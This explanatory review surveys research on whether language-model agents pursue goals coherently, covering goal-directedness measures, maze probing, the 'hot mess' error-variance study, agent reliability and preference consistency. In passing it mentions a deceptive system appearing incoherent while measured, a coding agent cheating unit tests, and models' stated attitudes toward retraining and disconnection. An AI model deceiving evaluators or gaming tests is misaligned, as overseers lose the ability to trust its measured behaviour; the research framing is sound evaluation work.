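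In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, and cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives 80% probability to moving toward the cheese, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. The average for a random guess is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

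A mouse that always moves right also reaches the cheese half the time, but it scores 0, because assuming it wants cheese doesn't help predict its movements. MEG can make the same distinction among the three agents that had to confirm the refund function in four situations. If the assumed goal is to confirm the function and all four situations are equally common, the repeater and the random agent both score 0. The flexible agent scores about 0.95 out of a maximum of ln 4, or 1.39.

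A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this behavior isn't accidental either, and suggest optionally giving such scores a minus sign.

The experiments used a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal square while wind pushes it toward a cliff. MEG fell toward 0 as the researchers mixed more random moves into good behavior. It also fell when they enlarged the goal region, even though the agent still behaved optimally. Success on an easy task is weaker evidence of pursuit because many ways of behaving would achieve it.

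MEG doesn't separate pursuit from capability, as Everitt's ratio tries to. A mouse that loves cheese but smells it correctly only 80% of the time, and always follows its nose, behaves exactly like a mouse with a perfect nose and a weaker interest in cheese. An observer could tell them apart by predicting each mouse's movements from what it smelled instead of where the cheese actually was. The first mouse would then score 0.69. Doing the same for a language model would require knowing what the model believes about its situation. Everitt, who worked on both measures, and his colleagues later criticized approaches like MEG for ignoring differences in capability.

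MEG also describes an agent's behavior only in the situations where the observer measured it. An agent that scores highly there may behave quite differently elsewhere, and MacDermott and colleagues leave to future work the problem of telling true goals from ones that fit only the test situations. Calculating MEG requires running many alternative behaviors in the same environment, which may be impractical for tasks as complicated as real software work.

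### Looking inside a reasoning model

If failure can come from false beliefs as well as weak pursuit, it would help to know what a model believes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to read these beliefs from inside GPT-OSS-20B, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had to cross a grid to a goal square, one move at a time, with the whole grid visible as text. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

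The model's moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and more maze-like. The researchers then changed grids while keeping the difficulty constant, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, transposing them (swapping rows and columns), or exchanging the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference across 300 pairs of grids. This is a modest example of cross-context consistency, because the model headed for the same square even when rotating the grid changed the correct moves, though always in the same kind of puzzle.

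Keys made the model less consistent. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now-useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went toward the key. On another grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs.

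Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a forecaster who assumed only that the model was trying to reach the goal square would have predicted its behavior on the rotated grids but missed its attraction to keys. A forecaster who thought about how keys usually work in games might have predicted that attraction. The useless key rarely kept the model from the goal, which it reached in 98.9% of the runs without a door.

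To study the model's beliefs, the researchers used probes, which are small programs trained to extract information from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The best probe identified what was in each square with about 70% accuracy, and up to 76% on one size of grid. It located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average, even on the largest grids, but was poor at identifying walls.

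The researchers then checked whether bad moves made sense on the map extracted by the probe. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on that map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from inaccurate beliefs and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This may be too generous to the model, because with only four possible moves, some mistakes will fit an imprecise map by chance. Across all moves, the real grid also generally predicted the model's behavior better than the extracted map did, which suggests that the probe missed some of the model's information about the grid.

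Other probes tested for plans by predicting the model's moves. A probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time after the model had reasoned and 42% of the time before, compared with 25% for guessing. The best probe for the first five moves used activations from before the reasoning and got all five right in 7% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The extracted maps became less accurate after reasoning, so the model may have been shifting from representing the whole grid toward representing its next action.

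A probe can find information that a model never uses. To test whether the model relied on these representations, the researchers replaced some of its activations with ones from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere. This changed the model's actions only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. The evidence that the maps and plans guide behavior is therefore still weak.

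The study used full visibility partly because the models struggled without it. When fog hid part of the grid, GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger reasoning model, avoided the walls but repeated the other mistakes. Its reasoning mostly concerned the next step and ignored its past moves. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to training on math and code that doesn't carry over to mazes, but they didn't test that explanation.

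### Who supplies the goal?

All of these methods require a researcher to propose a goal before measuring anything. Everitt's ratio requires a task score, and the grid study requires a goal square to determine which moves are correct. A model pursuing a different goal may get a low result, but that result won't show what the other goal is. For example, developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, which would discourage it from measuring blocks repeatedly. Everitt and colleagues note that their measure would count this as weak pursuit of the assigned goal, though the model might be pursuing brevity very consistently.

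With MEG, an observer can relax this requirement a little by searching a family of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behavior. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region in their grid, they found through this search that the agent was heading specifically for the nearest goal squares. But the search may miss the best function, and the observer still has to choose which features of the world the functions can refer to. For example, an observer who considers only the location of the cheese cannot discover that the mouse wants warmth.

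The observer also cannot let the functions refer to everything. If they could refer to the agent's own actions, the mouse that always moves right would get the full 0.69. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes.

As Arghal and colleagues summarize it, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioral measures also break down when a goal is coarse or underspecified, or when several agents are involved. Unlike "build the tallest tower," the goal "make this code easier to maintain" has no exact score, and two engineers might disagree about whether an agent had pursued it at all.

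Researchers who examine a model's internals still need a candidate goal to look for. Arghal's probes searched for a square that the researchers had already labeled as the goal. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) also looks for goals in activations. It finds that in simple, controlled tasks the model often rereads its goal from the instructions when it selects its next operation, so the goal detected there is largely the one researchers wrote into the prompt.

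## Do errors become more consistent as models grow and runs lengthen?

Everitt's ratio and MEG both start from a goal that a researcher proposes, while another approach starts from a model's mistakes. If an agent gets the refund task wrong in the same way every time, the failure has a systematic cause, which could be a goal that nobody intended. Failures that differ each time probably don't serve any one goal.

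In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) built a measure on this idea to study whether very capable AI systems will fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions further no goal. They found that a model's errors become less consistent as its runs get longer, but that consistency neither rises nor falls steadily as models get larger.

### The survey behind the theory

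The name comes from a 2023 blog post by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic researcher who also worked on the paper. His hot mess theory holds that as entities become more intelligent, their behavior tends to become less coherent and harder to describe with a single goal. To test this, he had four people list a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions. Five other people ranked the entities by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. Entities judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent. This held separately for living creatures, AI models and organizations.

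The result depends on what the raters took coherence to mean. Sohl-Dickstein asked them how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behavior, and also how well the entity avoided undermining itself. In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one commenter argues that these are different questions. A thermostat does better than Google on the first because it has one simple aim and Google has many, though Google might still pursue each of them skillfully. Someone who repeatedly makes and abandons the same commitment does badly on the second, even if the goal is simple. The survey may therefore show only that people think intelligent entities have more complicated goals.

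### Splitting an error into two parts

The 2026 paper adds a measurement that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model. The researchers give a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Statisticians usually apply this formula to many models trained on different samples of data. Hägele and colleagues apply it to a single trained model, and vary only the random choices it makes as it writes and, on some tests, the example questions in its prompt. They then define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

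error-incoherence = variance / error

A value of 0 means the model's errors are the same every time, and a value of 1 means they have no systematic part.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A model that is wrong 8 times in 10 averages 0.2. That is 0.8 short of a perfect score, so its bias² is 0.64. Its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A model that is wrong 2 times in 10 averages 0.8, so its bias² is only 0.04, but its variance is also 0.16.

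| Wrong answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in 10 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 2 in 10 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

The two models' answers vary equally, but the better model has four times the error-incoherence because it has so little bias. On a single two-choice question, a model that is wrong with probability q has an error of q and a variance of q(1 − q), so its error-incoherence is 1 − q. Any model that improves on the question without becoming perfect therefore gets a higher incoherence score.

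Over a set of questions, error-incoherence can rise or fall as a model becomes more accurate. The researchers calculate it by dividing the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. Suppose a model gets each of ten questions wrong half the time. Its total variance is 2.5 and its total error is 5, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. A second model always gets eight of the questions right and always misses the other two. Its total error is 2 and it has no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A third model is as accurate as the second but misses each question 20% of the time. Its total variance is 1.6, so its error-incoherence is 0.8.

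For two-choice questions, error-incoherence is the chance that the model will answer correctly if we pick one of its wrong answers at random and ask that question again.

When a question has more than two options, switching between wrong answers also counts as variance. A model that always misses a four-choice question but picks each wrong option equally often has an error-incoherence of one third under squared error. Hägele and colleagues mainly use a logarithmic version of the formula for multiple-choice questions, but found the same broad patterns with squared error.

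### Longer runs have less consistent errors

The experiments, run in summer 2025, used three commercial reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and openly available Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Between them, the models answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and general-knowledge questions (MMLU), fixed bugs in real software (SWE-bench), and answered questions about their own attitudes, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question. In SWE-bench, where unit tests check each repair, they recorded which tests passed in each run, so each test has two possible outcomes, like the two-choice question above.

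Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, divided them into equal groups, and calculated error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with length in every setting. On SWE-bench, where they measured length by number of actions, o3-mini's errors were the most consistent overall but lost consistency fastest as runs grew longer. On GPQA, error-incoherence rose along nearly the same line for all sizes of Qwen3, although the larger ones answered more questions correctly.

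The researchers also asked the attitude questions without answer options and measured how much the meaning of the models' free answers varied. With a few exceptions, the answers varied more when the models reasoned for longer. On one multiple-choice question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose this example for its unusually high variance.

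Models may reason for longer because the questions are harder, and accuracy did fall as reasoning got longer. One commenter on the critique considers the main finding trivial for this reason. The commenter argues that models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but that there is no reason to expect them to pursue bad goals more often there, so mistakes account for a larger share of failures.

The worked example shows that this isn't quite automatic. On a single two-choice question, a higher error rate means lower error-incoherence. Error-incoherence can rise on such questions while accuracy falls only if fewer of the errors come from questions the model always misses. One plausible explanation is that models write little when they are sure of an answer, so the errors they make in those cases recur every time. Long reasoning would then be a sign of doubt. Different models did tend to reason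 at length about the same GPQA questions, although human difficulty ratings didn't clearly predict which ones.

To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence on both GPQA and SWE-bench, even though the two groups had similar average accuracy.

This is better evidence than the comparison between questions, but it doesn't show that extra reasoning makes the errors less consistent. A model that happens to start with an unpromising idea may write more and also reach an unusual answer. The pattern could also come from the questions. If a short argument can support only one or two of the options, but a long argument can make any of them look plausible, anyone's answers would vary more after long reasoning.

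### More reasoning on purpose, and averaging

Users can set a budget for how much a model may reason, which allows a more direct test. Raising the budget on GPQA improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that writing more is not enough on its own to make errors less consistent.

Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget helps models backtrack and correct themselves, though the companies don't disclose how the budgets work. The researchers looked for signs of self-correction by counting how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning, but got no clear result.

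Averaging several attempts had a stronger effect. The researchers had o4-mini answer each GPQA question 320 times with a probability for each option, then averaged these probabilities over groups of up to 32 attempts. As expected in theory, doubling the group size halved the variance and left the bias unchanged.

In the two-choice example, averaging 16 attempts would cut each model's variance from 0.16 to 0.01. Error-incoherence would drop from 0.8 to 0.2 for the better model and from 0.2 to less than 0.02 for the worse one. But the worse model's error would only drop from 0.80 to 0.65, so it would still be badly wrong, and more consistently wrong than before. Averaging also rarely suits agents, because many of their actions, such as issuing a refund, are irreversible.

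### Larger models show a mixed picture

To study the effect of size, Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence was lower on the easy questions but higher on the hardest ones, though the researchers call that last trend noisy. On those hardest questions, bias shrank with size about as fast as in the other groups, while variance shrank much more slowly.

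A rise in error-incoherence on hard questions can reflect improvement. If a small model always gives the same wrong answer to a question and a larger one gets it right half the time, the larger model has higher error-incoherence but is more accurate. On easy questions, a large model's remaining errors may mostly be ones it makes with confidence.

The researchers repeated the test on Gemma3 and Llama3, two model families without built-in reasoning. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size for Gemma3 but not for Llama3. The critic points out that Gemma3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the fifth. He or she also thinks the upward slopes for Qwen3 look like noise, and objects that the paper's abstract emphasizes the settings in which larger models did worse.

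The revised abstract keeps that emphasis but adds that the effect of model size depends on the experiment. In the revised blog post accompanying the paper, Hägele and colleagues describe the effect of size as inconsistent and call the finding about long tasks their most robust. This reading seems right. Their statistical analysis also found that reasoning length predicts error-incoherence much better than model size does.

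None of these results isolates the effect of reasoning training. The researchers compared pretrained, chat-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen3 only on accuracy, which improved fastest with model size in the reasoning versions.

### Learning to walk downhill

Hägele and colleagues also trained their own small models on an artificial task: reaching the lowest point of a valley by taking short steps of equal length. The valley had four dimensions and was much steeper in some directions than in others. A conventional program produced 20,000 example walks from random starting points, and the models, which had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to predict each next step as a string of digits. The researchers then had each model take 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

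Larger models ended up closer to the bottom, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

According to the critique, this confuses a lack of ability with a tendency to do the wrong thing. The smallest models missed the bottom because they couldn't follow the path, and it would be odd to say they were heading for some other goal. A defender of the paper replies in the discussion that the faster fall in bias is still evidence, though of uncertain strength, that models learn the right target before they become good general-purpose optimizers.

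The critique seems right that the measure can't distinguish these causes, because bias is only the distance between the average result and the target. To know whether a biased model couldn't reach the target or was pursuing a different goal, researchers would need something like Everitt's estimate of what the model could have achieved.

The models in this experiment always chose the most probable digit, so a second walk from the same point would have ended in the same place. All the variation therefore came from the different starting points, which makes this the closest the paper comes to testing end-invariance. The larger models were more consistent by that standard, since they ended closer to the same point wherever they started, even though their error-incoherence was higher.

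However, these models learned only by imitation, so they never practiced recovering from their own mistakes. In that respect, they are more like pretrained models than like agents trained with long-horizon reinforcement learning.

### From varied errors to industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

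According to the critique, this conclusion relies on the everyday meaning of "incoherent". A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost entirely incoherent by the paper's definition, but it hardly ever fails. Another commenter adds that varied behavior can be the best strategy. A good rock paper scissors player has to be unpredictable, and a measure that treats variation as noise would give that player a worse score.

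The contributor who conceded that the word had caused confusion also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for future AI. The researchers call their measure "error-incoherence" in the revised paper, and they softened parts of the blog post.

The paper's defender sets out a more serious argument for the conclusion. A capable system with the wrong goal would usually know the best action for that goal and take it every time, so its failures should be consistent. If capable models fail inconsistently, that is some evidence that they aren't such systems. The critique's author answers that a deceptive system could look friendly and "incoherent" while researchers were measuring it. This reply has some force because every main test in the paper has a known target, and a system trying to look well behaved would have reason to hit it.

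The paper makes an important exception for cases where developers reward the wrong thing, for example by using tests that don't fully capture what they want. As a model gets better at earning the reward, its variance shrinks, and so does the gap between its behavior and the training objective. The gap between that objective and what the developers intended remains, and Hägele and colleagues worry that it would then come to dominate the error. They believe this was not a significant problem in their own tasks. Where it does occur, though, their measure may miss it, because a coding agent that passed every unit test by cheating would count as having made no error.

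### Do newer agents repeat their results?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied newer models and counted successes as well as failures. They borrowed their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where working on average isn't enough. Their twelve metrics fall into four groups: consistency between repeated runs, robustness to small changes, predictability (mainly whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety.

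The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, which may require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The second was 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They excluded the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them. Each agent attempted each task five times.

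Their measure of outcome consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The two models in the worked example both score 0.36, because their success rates of 0.2 and 0.8 are equally far from one half. The same two models had error-incoherence values of 0.2 and 0.8, so the choice of measure can change how two models compare.

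Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but outcome consistency stayed low in all the models, which often failed tasks they had solved on another attempt. An overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs differ more.

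Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, but they were not significantly more consistent on τ-bench. The comparison may be unfair to them because the researchers set the non-reasoning models to always choose the most probable next word. That setting isn't available for reasoning models, so they ran with their usual randomness.

Consistency can also fall because a model has improved. A model that used to fail a task every time and now solves it in half its attempts is better, but its outcome consistency has dropped from 1 to 0. Some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks, probably because they reliably failed them. Five attempts are also too few to measure consistency exactly, so a model whose true success rate is one half will score 0.2 on average instead of 0. Readers found a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency, so figures quoted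 from that version may be wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues compared the agents' actions as well as their results. Agents used a similar mix of actions from run to run, but in a different order. In the refund task, for example, an agent might always read the code, edit it and run a test, but sometimes write the test before the fix. The researchers count this as lower consistency, though they acknowledge that exploring several routes may help an agent cope with obstacles. A low score on this measure is therefore not evidence that an agent lacks a goal.

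### A second run is not a second situation

The same study's robustness tests come closer to measuring consistency across contexts because they change the situation slightly. The researchers reworded requests, renamed tool parameters, changed date formats, and made some tool calls fail. Most models kept nearly all of their accuracy when calls failed or formats changed. Rewording requests lowered accuracy more, especially on GAIA, where it fell markedly for several models.

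The tool faults were mild, which may explain why paraphrases caused more trouble. The test injected a fault into 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode the surrounding program retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only about 10% of the time, so an agent would see an error in about 2% of its calls. High scores on this test therefore don't show that the agents could find another way to do a task when their usual tool failed.

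Cross-sample consistency, measured by repeated runs of the same task, has not kept pace with accuracy. In Hägele's results, errors vary most when a model reasons or acts for a long time, at least in models from 2025. But cross-sample consistency can be higher or lower than cross-context consistency. The repeater, which always entered the usual test command, was perfectly repeatable but succeeded in only one of four situations at confirming that the refund function worked.

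Another agent might try to confirm the fix in all four situations and still fail differently each time, because there are many ways to get a difficult bug wrong. Its errors would be highly incoherent by Hägele's measure. But a forecaster who assumed that it wanted a working function would still predict much of its behavior, such as running checks and abandoning repairs that failed them, though not whether it would succeed.

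Variation between runs limits how well anyone can predict a single run. If an agent succeeds at a task in 8 runs out of 10 and nothing distinguishes the runs in advance, no forecaster can predict the outcome correctly more than 80% of the time on average. This limit applies equally to goal attribution and the data-similarity account. To compare the two accounts, researchers would have to give an agent the same assignment in several situations, with several runs in each, and separate the differences between situations from the differences between runs in the same situation.

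## Do a model's preferences stay the same when the setting changes?

Several groups have tested whether models keep the same preferences across settings. They asked models to choose between outcomes or values, then changed how they asked.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim. In *Utility Engineering*, they argue that language models form coherent value systems, and that larger models' values are more coherent. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. A model saw two descriptions at a time and had to answer "A" or "B" to show which it would prefer. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and swapped the order of the options because a model with no clear preference may keep choosing the same letter. They tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models,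 all chat-tuned and from 2023 and 2024.

They then tried to summarize each model's choices with a utility function. Because models don't always repeat their choices, each outcome's score has an average, μ, and a variance, σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between two scores into a probability. If the averages are equal, the formula gives 50%. If x's average is 1 point higher and each variance is 0.5, it gives 84%.

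The researchers fitted the scores to some of a model's choices and used them to predict others. The predictions became steadily more accurate as models got larger. Larger models also had fewer intransitive preferences, such as choosing a kayak over a horse, the horse over a parrot and the parrot over the kayak. For the largest models, the chance that three randomly picked outcomes formed such a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% if the choices were random.

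This is a real regularity. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, so an average and a variance for each outcome are much shorter to write down than the list of choices they predict.

### What a transitive ranking leaves open

A system's choices can be transitive even if it has nothing like values. For example, a system that always chose the longer description would never produce a cycle, and scores based on length would predict its choices perfectly. Nothing suggests that these models followed such a crude rule, but a transitive ranking shows only that some fixed score orders the options in this question format. It doesn't show that the same score applies in other settings.

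The fall in cycles may also come partly from steadier answers. Suppose two models have the same ranking, but one departs from it in 10% of its answers and the other in 1%. Three sampled answers will form a cycle about 9% of the time for the first model and 1% of the time for the second. The second model answers more consistently across samples, but its values are no more coherent.

Mazeika and colleagues varied the format for two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabeled the options, and put long software engineering logs before the questions. The scores stayed highly correlated, which is good evidence that the scores don't depend on superficial features of the prompt. But in every version, the model still had to state a choice between the same kinds of descriptions. Two models from one developer are also too few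 to tell whether this stability increases with size.

In a test somewhat closer to ordinary use, models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time, and smaller models did so less often. This suggests that the scores carry over to another format, though far from perfectly.

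Other changes of format gave different answers. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny preferring one country's population over another's when asked directly.

The study included no reasoning models, so it is evidence about capability, not reasoning training. It also found that larger models' scores are more alike, which the researchers suspect is because their pretraining data overlaps. If so, someone who holds the data-similarity account could also have expected larger models to give more orderly answers, because they learn the shared patterns in that data more accurately.

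### From general principles to particular cases

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, looked for a gap between the two in leading commercial models. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and turned each into concrete cases. In one case, an autonomous car will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves and hits someone else.

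One measure is the gap between how often a model favors a principle in general and how often it follows that principle in specific cases. If a model favored a principle in nine of ten paraphrases but followed it in half of the cases, the gap would be 0.4. The average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Some of that gap isn't inconsistency, because a general question and its matching case can be about different things. One general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. In the matching case, the model plays Peter, who is attractive and earns $80,000 a year, and says which of two women he likes. A model could answer that most people care more about money and still play Peter as someone who puts looks first. The study also included too few models to show whether the gap shrinks with capability.

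Forcing a model to choose may distort the comparison between its stated and revealed preferences. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested this with 24 models and 16 values, including privacy, truthfulness and creativity. They measured stated preferences by asking which of two values should take priority, and revealed preferences by giving the models 3,000 dilemmas and recording which values each chosen action supported. They then ranked the values by each method and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

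In some versions, the models could also answer "equal" or "depends". The last column below gives the correlation between a model's capability and the agreement between its stated and revealed preferences, for the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Where models could answer "equal" or "depends" | Stated-revealed agreement | Relation to capability |
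|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely between models | −0.20 (p = 0.47) |
| Stated preferences only | Higher in most models | 0.58 (p = 0.02) |
| Stated and revealed preferences | Near zero or negative in many models | −0.04 (p = 0.88) |

For Llama 3.1 405B, agreement rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could decline to state a preference. Mahajan and colleagues think this option raises agreement because it removes comparisons on which a model has no firm view.

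The positive relation with capability is the best evidence here that more capable models act more in line with what they say. But it appeared under only one of the three procedures, and it fell to 0.42 (p = 0.11) when measured with another standard correlation coefficient.

The poor agreement in the last row is also hard to interpret. Many models answered "depends" or "equal" so often that few decisive choices remained to rank. Even an agent with firm goals may sensibly answer "depends", because whether privacy outweighs safety depends on what a leak would reveal and who might get hurt.

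Mazeika's group partly answers the criticism of forced choices. They counted a model as indifferent when it always picked the same letter, and the utility function then fitted its other choices much better. This accounts for a model that has no preference between two outcomes, but not for one that would have a strong preference if it knew more.

Mahajan's group also put each model's stated ranking in its instructions and told the model to follow it in the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and the Claude models' choices moved further away.

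### The same vote in two wordings

A stricter test keeps the payoffs the same and changes the wording. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models from 11 families a life-or-death vote in which anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies unless enough others also choose B.

One prompt describes the choice from the individual's side. You survive if you choose A, and you die if you choose B and fewer than half of people do the same. The other prompt describes it from the group's side. If most people choose A, those who chose B die, and if most choose B, everyone survives.

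Each model answered each prompt 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers under the individual wording and 68.8% under the group wording. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it. The three DeepSeek models rose from 25% to 35%, a change that was not statistically significant.

Although the payoffs match, the wordings may lead an agent to expect different votes from the others. An agent that wants as many people as possible to survive should choose B only if it thinks B has a reasonable chance of winning. The group wording includes the fact that everyone could survive, which might make B seem more popular. The agent's goal could therefore stay the same while its beliefs about the other voters changed.

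This explanation doesn't work for an agent that cares only about its own survival, because A is always safe. So the result is strong evidence against a stable aim of self-preservation in this setting, but weaker evidence against a stable concern for others.

Wang and Zhang don't break the results down by model size, but they report an exploratory comparison of runs with and without visible reasoning. The share choosing B rose by 76 points (from 5.4% to 81.1%) in runs without visible reasoning and by 25 points (from 0.3% to 25.4%) in runs with it.

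So reasoning may make models much less sensitive to wording. But Wang and Zhang didn't match the two groups of runs by model, so the models that reasoned may have differed in other ways. Reasoning may also simply help a model notice that A is always safe, which would be a gain in capability.

Another experiment gives less reason to think that reasoning makes choices more regular. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The researchers fitted a formula that gives each attribute a fixed weight. On new problems across three themes (drugs, public policy and software), it predicted 80.4% of the models' choices.

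They tested four model families, each with and without reasoning, which gave 12 comparisons. With reasoning, the formula predicted the models' choices less well in eight comparisons and better in three. Reasoning may have made the models weigh attributes less consistently, or in a more complicated way than the formula allows.

The models also named the attribute that mattered most to each choice, but it matched the formula's only 61% of the time. Reasoning improved the match in three model families and worsened it in the fourth. Freedman and Toni fitted the formula separately for each theme, so their main result doesn't show whether a model that puts safety first when choosing drugs would also do so when choosing policies.

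### From questionnaires to games

A more direct test is to measure a model's preferences in one setting and use them to predict its actions in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) did this with Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, three open models of about 30 billion parameters.

The models played three two-player games. In the public goods game, each token a player contributes earns the pair more than one token but returns less than one to the contributor. In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose money if together they contribute too little. In the common-pool resource dilemma, the players draw on a shared stock that can collapse if they take too much. Choices also changed an environmental score, which was never converted into money. The partner followed a fixed rule stated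 in the prompt.

The researchers describe a player's preferences with one utility function for all three games:

U = m[(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × payoff gap + e × environment

The altruism weight, a, is 0 for a player who cares only about its own payoff and 0.5 for one who values both payoffs equally. The weights m, q and e express how much money, equality and the environment matter relative to one another. (A negative q means that the player likes inequality.)

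Their Preference-Behavior Model combines this function with five parameters for imperfect decisions, such as a tendency to repeat the last action or to look only one round ahead. Without these parameters, the researchers might mistake poor planning for selfishness. They fitted the weights separately to each game and to 15 elicitation instruments, short choice tasks such as dividing money with someone or giving up money to retire carbon permits.

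When given no instructions about what to value, the models seemed to have different preferences in the elicitation tasks than in the games. All three valued the other person's payoff about as much as their own in the elicitation tasks, but gave it a weight close to zero in every game. They also gave the environment less weight in the games.

The models earned more for themselves than the elicitation tasks predicted even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so this mismatch doesn't seem to be only a failure to plan ahead.

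Abels and colleagues then gave the models 24 persona profiles, which told them, for example, to care only about the environment or to balance money and equality. For the 23 profiles with a definite target, the estimated weights broadly followed the instructions. The last column below shows the average environmental weight for a persona whose target was 1.

| Setting | Correlation with assigned priorities | Weight for the purely environmental persona |
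|---|---|---|
| Collective-risk dilemma | 0.92 | 0.985 |
| Public goods game | 0.89 | 0.879 |
| Common-pool resource dilemma | 0.87 | 0.423 |
| Elicitation tasks | 0.83 | 0.945 |

The same instruction therefore produced much less concern for the environment in one game than in the others, despite the high overall correlations.

The researchers next used the weights and decision parameters from one game, without refitting them, to predict choices in another. They compared these predictions with those of a perfect planner that had the assigned priorities. The transferred predictions were generally at least as accurate, with modest exceptions such as Qwen's transfers to the common-pool game. They were more accurate in every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma.

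The comparison between elicitation tasks and games is slightly uneven, because the elicitation tasks' failure in the final round comes from models without personas, while the successful transfer between games comes from models with them. But even with personas, the weights for money and the environment generally agreed better between two games than between the elicitation tasks and a game.

A persona's instructions also stayed in the prompt in every game, so the transfer may show that models follow an instruction in similar ways, not that they have stable preferences of their own. (Whether they keep following one through hundreds of actions is a separate question.)

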